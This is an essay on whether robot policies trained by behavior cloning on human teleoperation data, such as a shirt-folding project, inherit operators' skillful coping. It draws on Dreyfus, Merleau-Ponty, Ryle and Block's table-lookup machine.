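# Do robot policies cloned from human teleoperation inherit the operators' skillful coping?

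## How a robot policy is cloned from a human operator

Behavior cloning trains a robot to imitate a person. The person drives the robot through a task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's movements. Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings to predict the person's next movement from the current camera images. The trained network runs on the robot as its policy, the function that computes the robot's next actions from its current observations.

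Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person, and the demonstrator is the person whose recorded actions serve as training data. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, quotes a handbook definition of teleoperation in which the human makes the "cognitive decisions" and the robot handles "their mechanical implementation". The paper credits behavior cloning to Dean Pomerleau, who in 1988 trained a network to steer a vehicle. Here, a clone is a policy trained by behavior cloning on teleoperation data.

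Demonstrators mostly respond to what they see rather than follow rules. When cloth bunches up, for example, they shift their grip. Does a network trained on their movements acquire the ability that produced them, or only a record of the movements?

### Folding a shirt by remote control

Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of such a case. The robot is a pair of arms, each with seven joints and a gripper. The operator holds two smaller, 3D-printed "leader" arms, which cost about 120 euros each, and the robot's "follower" arms copy their joint angles. A strap ties the operator's wrist to the leader arm so that the robot also copies twists of the hand, and a foot pedal starts and stops the recording. The task is to fold a T-shirt, which starts in a heap in the harder version. The operator spreads it out, folds it four times, rotates it and puts it aside.

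At each time step, thirty times a second, the computer stores three images, one from a camera between the arms and one from a camera on each wrist. It also stores sixteen numbers for the positions of the follower arms (seven joint angles and a gripper opening per arm) and sixteen for where the operator has put the leader arms. The images and follower positions are the observation, and the leader positions are the action. The rig has no force sensors, touch sensors or microphone. Hugging Face treats the wrist cameras as a rough substitute for touch, since a slipping grip is often visible from close up.

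The leader's position is logged as the action, even though the follower does the folding, because follower positions alone would not capture the force applied. When the operator presses a crease flat, for example, the follower stops at the table while the operator's hand moves a little further. The motors push harder the further the follower lags behind its target, so the gap between the two positions determines the force. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced the widely copied two-armed rig ALOHA, gives this reason for recording the leader.

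Hugging Face ran eight of these stations and used more than 25 shirts to record 5,688 episodes, about 131 hours in total. The average episode lasts a little under a minute and a half. For training, the software splits the episodes into 14.1 million time steps, each pairing an observation with the action that went with it. The early episodes were slow and full of failed attempts, and the operators needed hours of practice before their movements became smooth. They met before each recording sprint to agree on one way of folding.

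### The objective

Call the observation in the $i$-th pair $o_i$, the action $a_i$, and the number of pairs $N$. Write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. In its squared-error form, behavior cloning looks for the $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(o_i) \rVert^2 .$$

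Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the action the network computes from the observation, and the double bars denote its distance from the operator's action over all sixteen numbers. If the operator had the left elbow at 45 degrees and the network outputs 43, that joint adds $2^2 = 4$ to the sum. Each training step computes this error on a small batch of pairs and changes $\theta$ slightly to reduce it, and the next step uses another batch. Hugging Face's first runs took 200,000 such steps, around 27 hours of computing.

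In the log-likelihood form the network returns a probability distribution over actions, and training raises the probability of what the operator did:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i) .$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability (strictly, probability density) that the policy assigns to action $a_i$ given observation $o_i$. The two forms are closely related, as Liu explains in the course notes *Imitation Learning*. If the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu_\theta(o)$, then $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ equals $-\lVert a - \mu_\theta(o)\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the squared error.

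A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits badly when operators do the same task in two different ways. If half the operators pick up the shirt by the left sleeve and half by the right, the squared error is smallest for a grip halfway between, where there may be no sleeve. Liu gives the example of a car that could turn left or right but drives straight on. A bigger network does not help, because it still predicts a distribution with one peak.

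Neither formula contains a term for whether the shirt ends up folded, so no one has to define a good fold. Training rewards only closeness to the operator's actions in the situations the operator encountered. Small mistakes can carry the robot into other situations, where the objective gives no direct guidance and further mistakes become more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error. Still, when Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared many versions of their policies on real robots in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, they found that policies whose computed actions were closer to the operators' on held-out recordings also tended to do better at the tasks.

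### Chunks, generative policies and vision-language-action models

Current clones usually compute an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy takes in a new observation. Hugging Face's chunks hold 30 actions, or one second of movement. The best policy takes 96 seconds on average to fold a crumpled shirt. One-second chunks cut the computations for a fold of that length from nearly 2,900 to about 96, which leaves fewer occasions for error to build up. However, the robot gets no feedback during a chunk. In the ordinary cloned policies that *Flash ALOHA* (2026) uses for comparison, the robot executes 50 actions, a full second of motion, before any new camera image can affect it. Many systems reduce this problem by computing the next chunk while the current one is still running.

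A generative policy deals with the two-sleeves problem by producing actions from random noise. In one version, flow matching, training mixes a recorded action $a$ with a random vector $z$ to get $x_s = s\,a + (1-s)\,z$, for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Given $x_s$, $s$ and the observation, the network is trained to output the direction $a - z$, which leads from noise to action. To act, the computer draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions for a few steps, and different draws can end at different sleeves.

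The usual explanation for why generative policies work so well, which Hugging Face repeats, is that they can represent the distinct strategies in their demonstrations. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 standard benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* and found little support. When they gave plain squared-error policies the same network designs, the generative policies' advantage nearly vanished except on a few tasks that demand high precision. On one of these, hanging a tool on a frame, they replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging should ruin performance if the samples fall into distinct strategies, but success only fell from 80% to 76%. They attribute the remaining advantage to computing the action in several steps, with noise added during training. The benchmarks are simulations, and policies trained on a large dataset from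 many operators might behave differently, but it would be rash to assume that a generative policy has learned its demonstrators' whole repertoire.

A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text. π0.5, which Hugging Face used for most of their experiments, takes in the three camera views, the joint positions and the written instruction "fold the t-shirt". A 2-billion-parameter language model combines these inputs, and a 300-million-parameter network uses flow matching to turn the result into a chunk of actions. Its makers had trained π0.5 on many robots and tasks before Hugging Face fine-tuned it on shirts, so the clone learned partly from many people besides the operators who folded the shirts.

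### How much data, and what comes of it

By the standards of 2026, 131 hours is a small dataset. Allshire and colleagues released what they describe as the largest open teleoperation collection, with 3,553 hours, 134,806 episodes and 195 tasks. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) has more than 500 hours from real homes in Southeast Asia, where operators drove a whole humanoid robot through chores such as restocking a fridge. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) covers laundry from the washing machine to the folded pile. Private collections are larger. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports that one Beijing centre has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers. Zhang also cites an industry estimate of about 500,000 hours for all of China's real-world interaction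 data, which is not only teleoperation. Collecting more data is expensive because every hour needs a robot and a person to drive it, and as Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*, robotics has no existing supply of examples comparable to the text on the internet.

Hugging Face's first attempts in the shirt project used the plain objective, which counts every time step equally. One model folded a shirt that was already laid flat in eight of ten trials and another in four of ten, but neither ever folded a crumpled one. The best later policy folded ten of ten flat shirts and eight of ten crumpled ones, which is the 90% success rate that Hugging Face advertises. For this policy, the team had selected and re-recorded 1,200 consistent episodes and trained a second network to estimate how far along a fold was. Training then gave full weight to time steps where the fold progressed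 and none to those where it went backwards. This weighting adds a standard of better and worse that the plain objective lacks. The data also included corrections, recorded when an operator took over from a failing policy. The team never tested the corrections separately, so how much they contributed is unknown.

Other results are just as uneven. Allshire and colleagues' final policies can fold a cardboard box and unlock a lockbox with a key. When they earlier compared designs trained on 7,000 hours of data, the best design threw all the plastic bottles into a bin in 73.5% of trials, but no design completed the task of turning mugs right side up in more than 2%. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), the company Figure tested its humanoids on whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported success in 56% of trials, compared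 with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a general-purpose model that folded T-shirts on a pair of industrial arms for which no one had collected any folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, which also reports the company's claim that experienced teleoperators do about as well on their first try with those arms. The model had learned from laundry folding on other robots, but it cannot have been repeating joint angles recorded on those arms. Its training also went beyond copying good demonstrations by using failed attempts, labelled as such.

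### The skill in question

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and longtime critic of artificial intelligence, used the term "skillful coping" for fluid, unreflective action that responds to what the situation calls for. He drew on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. For example, someone carrying a full mug of coffee through a crowded kitchen while talking to a friend tilts her wrist as the coffee swings, slows before the doorstep, and turns a shoulder to let a child run past, without interrupting the conversation. She could not say afterwards how far she tilted the mug. A practised teleoperator seems to cope in much the same way. When a sleeve slides out of the gripper, she often moves to recover it before she has thought about it.

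The dataset records the operator's hand movements, but it is disputed whether the cloned policy also inherits her coping. Some may hold that the clone has the skill because it does what a skilled person does in conditions no one recorded for it, such as folding shirts on unfamiliar robot arms. The gap between flat and crumpled shirts in Hugging Face's first runs fits better with a partial inheritance, in which the clone has learned responses that suit some scenes but lacks what it would need in others. A sceptic will call even that too generous and say that the network replays pieces of other people's movements, however cleverly it joins them. Cloning by itself may also settle very little, and the answer may depend on whether a person later corrects the robot when it fails, or the robot practises and learns from its own successes and failures. Some of this disagreement is about what trained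 networks do, but a good part of it is about what coping requires.

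## What skillful coping requires of a performer

Dreyfus took much of his account of coping from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* appeared in 1945. Dreyfus used it to argue against philosophers and AI researchers who explained skill as very fast rule-following, or as movement caused by a goal in the mind. The account mixes claims about what skilled people do, how they learned to do it, and what acting feels like to them. A test for a machine has to separate these claims, because a clone might match skilled people in one respect but not another.

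### From rules to responses

In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) describes five stages an adult goes through when learning to drive from an instructor. As a novice, she gets rules she can apply without experience, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. The rules ignore context, so she may shift too soon on a hill and stall. As an advanced beginner, she has heard enough engines to use their sound as well, and she shifts up when the motor seems to race and down when it seems to strain. She learns to recognize these sounds better from a few examples than from any description.

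At the next stage, competence, she notices more than she can handle and has to choose what to attend to. Leaving the freeway on a curved ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides she is going too fast. Then she has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot altogether or brake. No one gave her a rule for this, so she feels responsible for the choice. She is relieved if she gets round the curve and shaken if she starts to skid.

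A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels at once that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide what to do about it. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide that either.

The expert driver makes finer distinctions than the proficient driver. She has split situations that once looked alike into smaller classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, and he guesses that driving takes a similar number. The estimate came from psychologists who thought that the master remembers the positions. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus accepts the rough number but denies that the master needs to remember any of them.

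*The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* describes two cases that give this picture some support. In the first, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, add up numbers presented at about one per second while he played chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a master. This suggests that strong play needs little deliberate attention, but because the opponent was slightly weaker, the result can't show that deliberation adds nothing. In the second, Air Force psychologists recorded the eye movements of instructor pilots in simulated flight. The instructors taught beginners a fixed order for scanning the instruments and believed they still used it, but their eyes moved differently from one situation to the next, and the psychologists could find no rule in the movements.

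A performer need not go through Dreyfus's five stages to cope skillfully. Dreyfus used the example of an adult learning from an instructor because it is easy to describe, and he grants that people pick up many skills by imitation or by trial and error. Never having followed a rule therefore doesn't disqualify a clone. However, Dreyfus thinks that when events take a new turn, an expert is startled and at best returns to competence, the earlier stage in which she chooses a plan and reasons about it. A clone that has learned only from recorded actions has no such stage to return to.

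### The intentional arc

Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for the way a person's past dealings with things shape how things look to her now. On Dreyfus's reading, someone who acquires a skill gains dispositions to respond rather than a set of mental representations, and the world starts to look different to her. If a situation does not clearly call for one response, or if her response turns out badly, she learns to discriminate more finely, and the differences she now sees call for more refined responses.

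A skilled performer responds to a solicitation, a feature of the situation that the performer feels as a pull toward a particular action. This is narrower than an affordance, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for an action that a thing makes possible for a creature with a certain body and abilities. A chair affords sitting to people but not to flamingos, because people get tired and their knees bend the right way. But it solicits sitting only from people who grew up sitting on chairs, and Dreyfus points out that it would not have solicited sitting in traditional Japan.

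Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, describe the philosopher Erik Rietveld's further distinction between the actions a situation affords and those it solicits. Most of the actions a situation affords would be out of place at any given moment, and a person is solicited only by those that bear on her concerns. Patients with a disorder called utilization behaviour seem to lose this sense of relevance. They may start making a bed because it is there, even in someone else's house. A robot would have a similar problem if it folded every shirt within reach, including one its owner was about to put on, even if it folded them neatly.

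The performer's response must also depend on the object itself. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, White discusses Dreyfus's comparison of a basketball player dribbling with a mime pretending to dribble. Even the best mime cannot reproduce the player's movements exactly, because the player's hand responds to the push of the ball and the bounce of the floor. By this standard, a robot that repeated an operator's joint angles regardless of where the shirt lay would be miming.

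### Maximal grip

"Maximal grip" is Merleau-Ponty's term for the tendency of a skilled body to move toward the best relation to its situation. In his example, visitors to a gallery drift toward the distance from which they can see a picture best, without working out what that distance is.

Dreyfus adds the example of a tennis swing. A beginner tries to watch the ball and keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in the game feels her arm go up and the racket come round to the right angle, though she may not be aware of the angle itself. She feels a tension when her position is off, and the tension eases as she corrects it. She could not say what the best position is, only whether she is getting closer to it. Dreyfus still counts the swing as her own action, partly because she could stop if she wanted to, which she could not do if an electrode in her brain were moving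 her arm.

A performer must be able to move toward a target she cannot specify. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher can do this because the player who gives the clues knows where the object is. To explain how a performer could do it without such help, Dreyfus draws on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how an animal's brain changes as it learns. In this model, experience shapes the brain's possible states into something like a landscape with valleys. A familiar kind of situation puts the brain near one of the valleys, and its activity then moves downhill. The slope gives a direction at every point, so nothing in the brain has to represent the bottom in advance. Freeman's theory was about perception, and Dreyfus conjectures that it also applies to a tennis swing.

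Merleau-Ponty compared the process of skillful coping to a soap bubble, which becomes round because each bit of film responds to the forces next to it. A soap bubble feels nothing, so it shows that something can move toward a better state without representing that state or feeling a tension until it gets there. A machine might do the same, and an experimenter could nudge it off course to check whether it recovers.

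A flow-matching policy starts from noise and follows directions that bring a set of numbers closer to the sort of action that operators took. This can resemble skillful coping, but the directions do not indicate whether the gripper is getting a better hold on the sleeve.

Dreyfus admits that relieving a felt tension fits the basic skills of getting around in the world better than it fits other kinds of coping, such as conversation. He also does not equate coping with success. White explains that Dreyfus would call a tennis player an expert even if she never learned a forehand and only chops at the ball, provided that she keeps responding fluently with the best chop available. White objects that this undervalues the player who stops to learn a forehand and plays awkwardly for a while. Still, if Dreyfus is even roughly right, the share of shirts that a robot folds is only indirect evidence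 about whether it copes.

### Five conditions

Dreyfus never gives a checklist, but his account contains at least five conditions that a performer could meet or fail separately.

| Condition | What it means for a driver | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination of situations, each paired with a response | She brakes differently on two ramps that a learner would treat alike | Responses |
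| Sensitivity to deviation from an optimum she cannot state | She corrects her line through a curve without knowing what the ideal line is | Responses; also experience, if she has to feel the deviation |
| Refinement through her own successes and failures | A skid changes how she takes the next wet curve | Learning |
| Emotional involvement and risk | The skid shakes her, and she feels responsible for it | Experience, with effects on learning |
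| Seeing the similarities that other people see | She treats an unfamiliar patch of ice as a slippery road | Responses to new cases, and so also learning |

A performer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Someone who watched thousands of hours of driving might learn to discriminate very finely between situations without ever having refined a skill through her own mistakes. Dreyfus allows that a being with no body could master chess by playing on an imagined board, so he does not think fine discrimination always requires a body like ours.

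Dreyfus's claim about emotion is the boldest of the five. He says a learner gets past competence only if she gives up her detachment and lets success and failure affect her. Enthusiasm and the fear of looking foolish are not enough. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* he says she must take responsibility for her choices and even brood over them, replaying her performance step by step until she absorbs it. He bases this on common experience rather than a study.

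Dreyfus says involvement helps because good and bad emotional experiences strengthen successful responses and inhibit unsuccessful ones. If that is all they do, a numerical reward might have the same effect in a machine. But Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, reads Dreyfus as also requiring that the outcome matter to the performer, because only then does a collection of objects become a situation in which some responses are called for and others are out of place. An effective training signal alone would not meet that requirement.

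Dreyfus considers recognizing the right similarities a basic difficulty for any network. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and a set of examples does not settle which resemblances matter. Suppose every shirt in a dataset lies on a white table. A network could learn to find the collar by its shape or by the contrast between its edge and the table. Either method would produce the right action on the recorded images, and the difference would appear only when someone changed the table. Dreyfus thinks people generalize alike largely because they have similar bodies, a claim that needs separate examination.

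The conditions that concern experience are the hardest to check from outside. In *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler address the worry that Dreyfus's absorbed expert is no different from someone on autopilot. They imagine a woman driving to work on two mornings. On Monday she is rested and attentive, changes gear smoothly and times the lights well. On Tuesday she is tired and arguing with her spouse by voice text. She grinds the gears, brakes hard to avoid running a red light, and arrives at work before she remembers that she had an appointment across town. They argue that the two drives would differ both for the driver and for a passenger who watched her closely. That is plausible for a person, because the passenger can assume that she is capable of attention. Smooth movement would be weaker evidence of attention in a robot, because whether a robot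 can pay attention at all is part of the question.

### What Dreyfus granted to neural networks

Dreyfus, though a famous critic of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Intelligence without representation* that neural networks "exhibit crucial structural features of the intentional arc". Once a trainer has paired inputs with suitable outputs, a network responds to similar inputs in similar ways. Its past affects its present response, even though it has no stored memory of particular cases to consult. No one has to specify how a new chess position resembles an old one, because the network treats positions as similar by responding to them in similar ways.

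This is close to a description of behavior cloning, with the operator as the trainer, so Dreyfus would have had little reason to deny that a clone could learn to make fine distinctions between situations. He added that in more sophisticated networks, the response depends both on the new input and on the state that earlier inputs have left the network in. He compared this state to the expectations that an expert brings to a situation. A policy that computes its actions only from the current camera images and joint positions has no such state.

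He also noted that networks of the time depended "on people giving them examples by pairing input and output". But he listed this among the limitations that further research might overcome, and pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own actions. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, he cited a simulation study his brother had co-written and said that a simulated learner of this kind starts out, like a novice, with a given goal and reports of success and failure, but gradually develops the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing at each moment. If this description is right, a machine can have at least a functional version of sensitivity to deviation.

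A policy trained by plain behavior cloning cannot refine its responses through its own results, because the recordings contain only the operator's successes and failures. Dreyfus expected research to remove this limitation, but he was much less optimistic about similarity and emotion. He thought a network with no body and "no emotional response to its failures and successes" would be very unlikely to recognize the similarities that people see.

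### Do experts act without thinking?

Many philosophers reject Dreyfus's claim that experts act without thinking, and their objections would change the list of conditions in different ways.

John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that the capacities people use in explicit thought are already at work in perception. When he and Dreyfus debated this in the 2000s, Dreyfus called mindedness "the enemy of embodied coping". McDowell replied that this splits a person from her own body, much as Descartes did. Dreyfus (2007) answered with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter who notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job. Dreyfus said that the carpenter is using a concept, but that most everyday activity, when it goes well, involves no such noticing.

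McDowell's objection need not mean that the carpenter thinks about the hammer as she swings it. White draws here on Rouse's distinction between two views. The first is that concepts actually operate in each skilled performance. The second is only that rational standards properly apply to the performance, so that it makes sense to ask the performer for her reasons. Dreyfus's descriptions of absorbed action count against the first view but not the second.

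If McDowell is right in this weaker sense, the performer must be able to make fine discriminations and also to think about what she responded to, as an operator does when she explains that she let go of the sleeve because the seam was tearing. A vision-language-action model contains a language model that might produce such an explanation, but the explanation would give the robot's reason only if the tearing seam had guided the movement.

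Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes Dreyfus's psychology more directly. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts do think consciously while they act, and that this does not harm their performance as long as they think about the right things.

Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011), in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, develop a similar view with examples from cricket. A batter facing a ball at 140 kilometres an hour has less than half a second to play a shot, too little time to deliberate. Yet the shot reflects what the batter knows about this bowler, the state of the match and the positions of the fielders. One elite player told them he says "watch the ball, play straight" to himself before every ball, just as the bowler is about to release it. Sutton and colleagues think these words are a cue that helps to reset the batter's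 movement or mood. They can't be a literal instruction, because elite batters look away from the ball earlier than novices do, toward the spot where they expect it to bounce. Sutton and colleagues add that many experts deliberately resist letting their actions become automatic, since automatic actions are harder to adjust.

A single player's report is weak evidence, and the instructor pilots show that experts can be wrong about what they do. The same caution applies to Dreyfus, who quotes the basketball player Larry Bird saying that he often didn't realize he had passed the ball until a moment later. Neither side can settle the matter by asking athletes. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose that cognitive processes contribute to almost all skilled action. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, also see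 automatic skill and explicit thought working together. Their example is two people cooking dinner who keep asking each other to chop something or add salt while doing the routine parts automatically. This middle position seems the most plausible, and it keeps most of Dreyfus's conditions.

Whether experts deliberate as they perform affects how one should judge a clone. Dreyfus treats the absence of deliberation as a mark of expertise, so a policy that turns images straight into movements can look more like an expert than a beginner. If Montero and Sutton's group are right, the same absence may be a defect. The optimum that guides a performer may also be partly expressible in words, since a good coach or a well-chosen phrase can sometimes help her toward it.

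The objection from Sutton's group also adds to the list the ability to alter a movement already under way in response to a thought, a memory or a remark. An experimenter could test for this ability because it shows in how a performer responds. If someone tells an operator halfway through a fold that the left shoulder of the shirt is torn, she will handle that side more gently from then on, even if she can't see the tear.

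## What it would mean for a copy to inherit a skill

Dreyfus's conditions describe a single performer, but inheritance involves two. A violin student may inherit her teacher's bow grip or her teacher's ability to hear when a note is slightly flat, and the second is much more valuable. A robot that learned from an operator might have acquired any of four things.

| What the copy inherits | What it can do | With a shirt |
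|---|---|---|
| The look | Reproduce the visible movement | The arms sweep and pinch as the operator's did |
| The responses | Do what the demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator faced | The gripper goes to whichever sleeve lies on top, as in the recordings |
| Recovery | Bring the task back on course in situations of its own making | After dragging the shirt half off the table, the robot pulls it back and carries on |
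| A standard | Tell better results from worse for itself, and act on the difference | The robot refolds a crooked collar, although the operators always left collars crooked |

A copy can have any of these without having the next one down.

### A piano roll, an apprentice and a forger

A player piano reads holes in a moving paper roll. In the early twentieth century, Sergei Rachmaninoff and other pianists made rolls on special pianos that recorded their timing and, in the better systems, how loudly they struck the keys. When someone plays back such a roll, the keys go down much as they did under the pianist's fingers. Suppose a pianist records the same piece in ten halls and plays more slowly in the ones with a long echo. The player piano will play whichever roll an attendant loads, but it can't adjust its tempo to the hall, because nothing in it responds to the echo. To handle a shirt by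 replaying an operator's logged joint angles, a robot would likewise need someone to lay the shirt exactly as it lay during the recording.

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) gives a reason why a recording can't fully capture a skill. A clown who trips on purpose may fall just as a clumsy man does, and a film of the two would show no difference. The clown's fall is skillful because of what he can do and would do in other circumstances. Ryle calls a skill a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, which is its tendency to shatter if something strikes it. A camera can't record a disposition, because a disposition isn't an event.

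If Ryle is right that a skill is a disposition, a teleoperation dataset contains exercises of the skill but not the skill itself. The clone may still have the skill, because a trained policy also has dispositions, in that it would return different actions for different images. Whether it has the skill depends on whether those dispositions are the right ones.

An apprentice in a laundry might learn the master's responses without learning how to recover from mistakes. In her first week she folds as he does, as long as the cloth lies the way it did for him. When she botches a fold in a way he never does, she has to call him over, because she has never seen anyone fix that mistake.

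A forger copying a painting can correct his mistakes. When his brush slips, he scrapes off the paint and tries again until the patch matches. His standard for the copy is likeness to the original, which he needs in front of him to compare. If the painter drew a hand badly, the forger has to draw it badly too. Behavior cloning also measures likeness, to the operator's actions, but only during training. A robot folding a new shirt has no operator's action to compare with its own, so it lacks even the forger's standard unless training has produced an equivalent in the network.

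After some years the apprentice may fold better than the master and tell him his collars are crooked. She began by imitating him and now has a standard of her own, so learning by imitation can't in itself prevent a learner from developing one. She may never acquire the look, though. If she is left-handed or has short arms, her movements will differ from his however good she becomes. The master may develop arthritis and still know a good fold when he can no longer catch a slipping sleeve. Ryle mentions literary critics who set out admirable rules of style in terrible prose. So the four are separate accomplishments, and a robot might have a later one without an earlier one. The look matters least, since a robot with very different arms could fold a shirt well without it.

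### Block's machine

It is harder to say what a copy has inherited if it gets everything right. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose replies in conversation are always sensible. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the questioner replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

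Block argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

1. The machine has this capacity. It would respond sensibly to what the questioner types and also to anything else she might have typed.
2. The machine is not intelligent. The intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers, and the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".
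3. Therefore the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how the behavior comes about.

Block holds that a machine can have intelligence of its own even though people built it. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however much the parents did to produce it. In the table machine, by contrast, someone thought of each reply beforehand. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them came up with it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, whose brilliant chess games are no evidence of his own brilliance, because he plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other.

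Block also contrasts the machine with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible answers because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never see what the questioner types. Teleoperation is like the radio, because the operator sees the shirt and the skill on display is hers. Once a clone takes over, she doesn't see the new shirt, so the policy must contain whatever adapts the robot's movements to it.

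Block's argument would deny skill to a clone whose processing was as simple as that of his machine, which only looks things up. It would not deny the clone skill merely because its responses came from operators. In a footnote, Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. Whether a clone's processing is that simple is a matter for experiments on trained networks.

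### Size and flexibility

The machine could not exist in practice. Block uses an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

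Block's reply to the philosophers he was arguing with is fair, but the size of the table matters a great deal for actual robots. He extends his argument to a robot with a stored movement for every possible sequence of camera pictures. Suppose the camera takes pictures of only ten by ten dots, each either black or white. There are $2^{100}$ possible pictures, or about $10^{30}$. At thirty pictures a second, one second of input can take about $10^{903}$ forms. By comparison, Hugging Face's shirt dataset has 14.1 million time steps. No clone can contain a complete table, so a clone that handles a wide range of new heaps must be doing something other than looking up the exact scene.

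A clone might still be doing something fairly simple. A program could store the 14.1 million pairs and, for each new image, return the action paired with the most similar stored image. This small table would have an answer for every scene, but the quality of the answer would depend on how the program measured similarity, which is the difficulty Dreyfus raised about networks in general. The impossible size of Block's table therefore rules out pure storage, but doesn't show how much a clone adds to what it stores.

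The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the ability to respond sensibly without explosive growth in the amount of searching. Block answered that this supports his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also found the condition ambiguous. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, but people might not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, since human thinking may also only delay it.

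Another reply is that the machine lacks flexibility. Block agrees that something is missing and calls it "richness" of processing. He suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. He doesn't require the processing to be humanlike, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processing, shows it to be unintelligent. The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008) that a table will fail any conversational test that takes place in a changing world unless people keep updating it. Block had answered that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, as Robinson Crusoe was on his island.

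Block's answer, that a machine could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of recent events, works for an hour's conversation. But a robot in a laundry has to deal with changes as they happen. New fabrics arrive, its gripper wears down and someone moves the table. In practice, a system with poor processing will eventually behave poorly, so an experimenter who varies the conditions enough can learn something about the processing from the behavior.

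A standard is harder to detect from outside. Block's robot would refold a crooked collar and, if it could speak, explain what was wrong with the collar, even though nothing in the robot compares one collar with another. The programmers made all those judgments when they filled in the table. To have a standard of its own, a copy needs an internal process that ranks results, including ones that no one ranked for it, and the ranking has to affect what it does. A simple mechanism might meet this requirement. Whether the results must also matter to the copy depends on what one thinks about bodies and needs.

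Block also imagines a robot that contains a description of a person's psychology, uses it to work out what she would do, and then does that. He doubts that working out what someone would think is itself thinking. Behavior cloning likewise trains a network to predict what an operator would do, so one might say that even a perfect clone only simulates a skilled person. But Block calls his own argument here incomplete, and a clone differs from his robot in that it need not contain any description of the operator's mind and has to find the sleeve in the image to predict where she would reach.

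### Drill and training

Block cites Ryle as an opponent because Ryle held that judging whether a performance is intelligent means asking about capacities and skills rather than hidden causes. But Ryle thought some acquired capacities were only habits, not skills. When a person acts from habit, he says, each performance is a replica of the ones before. In intelligent practice, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". For example, a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind tests her footing and saves her strength. If she slips, she tends not to repeat the mistake, and if a new trick works, she keeps it and improves on it.

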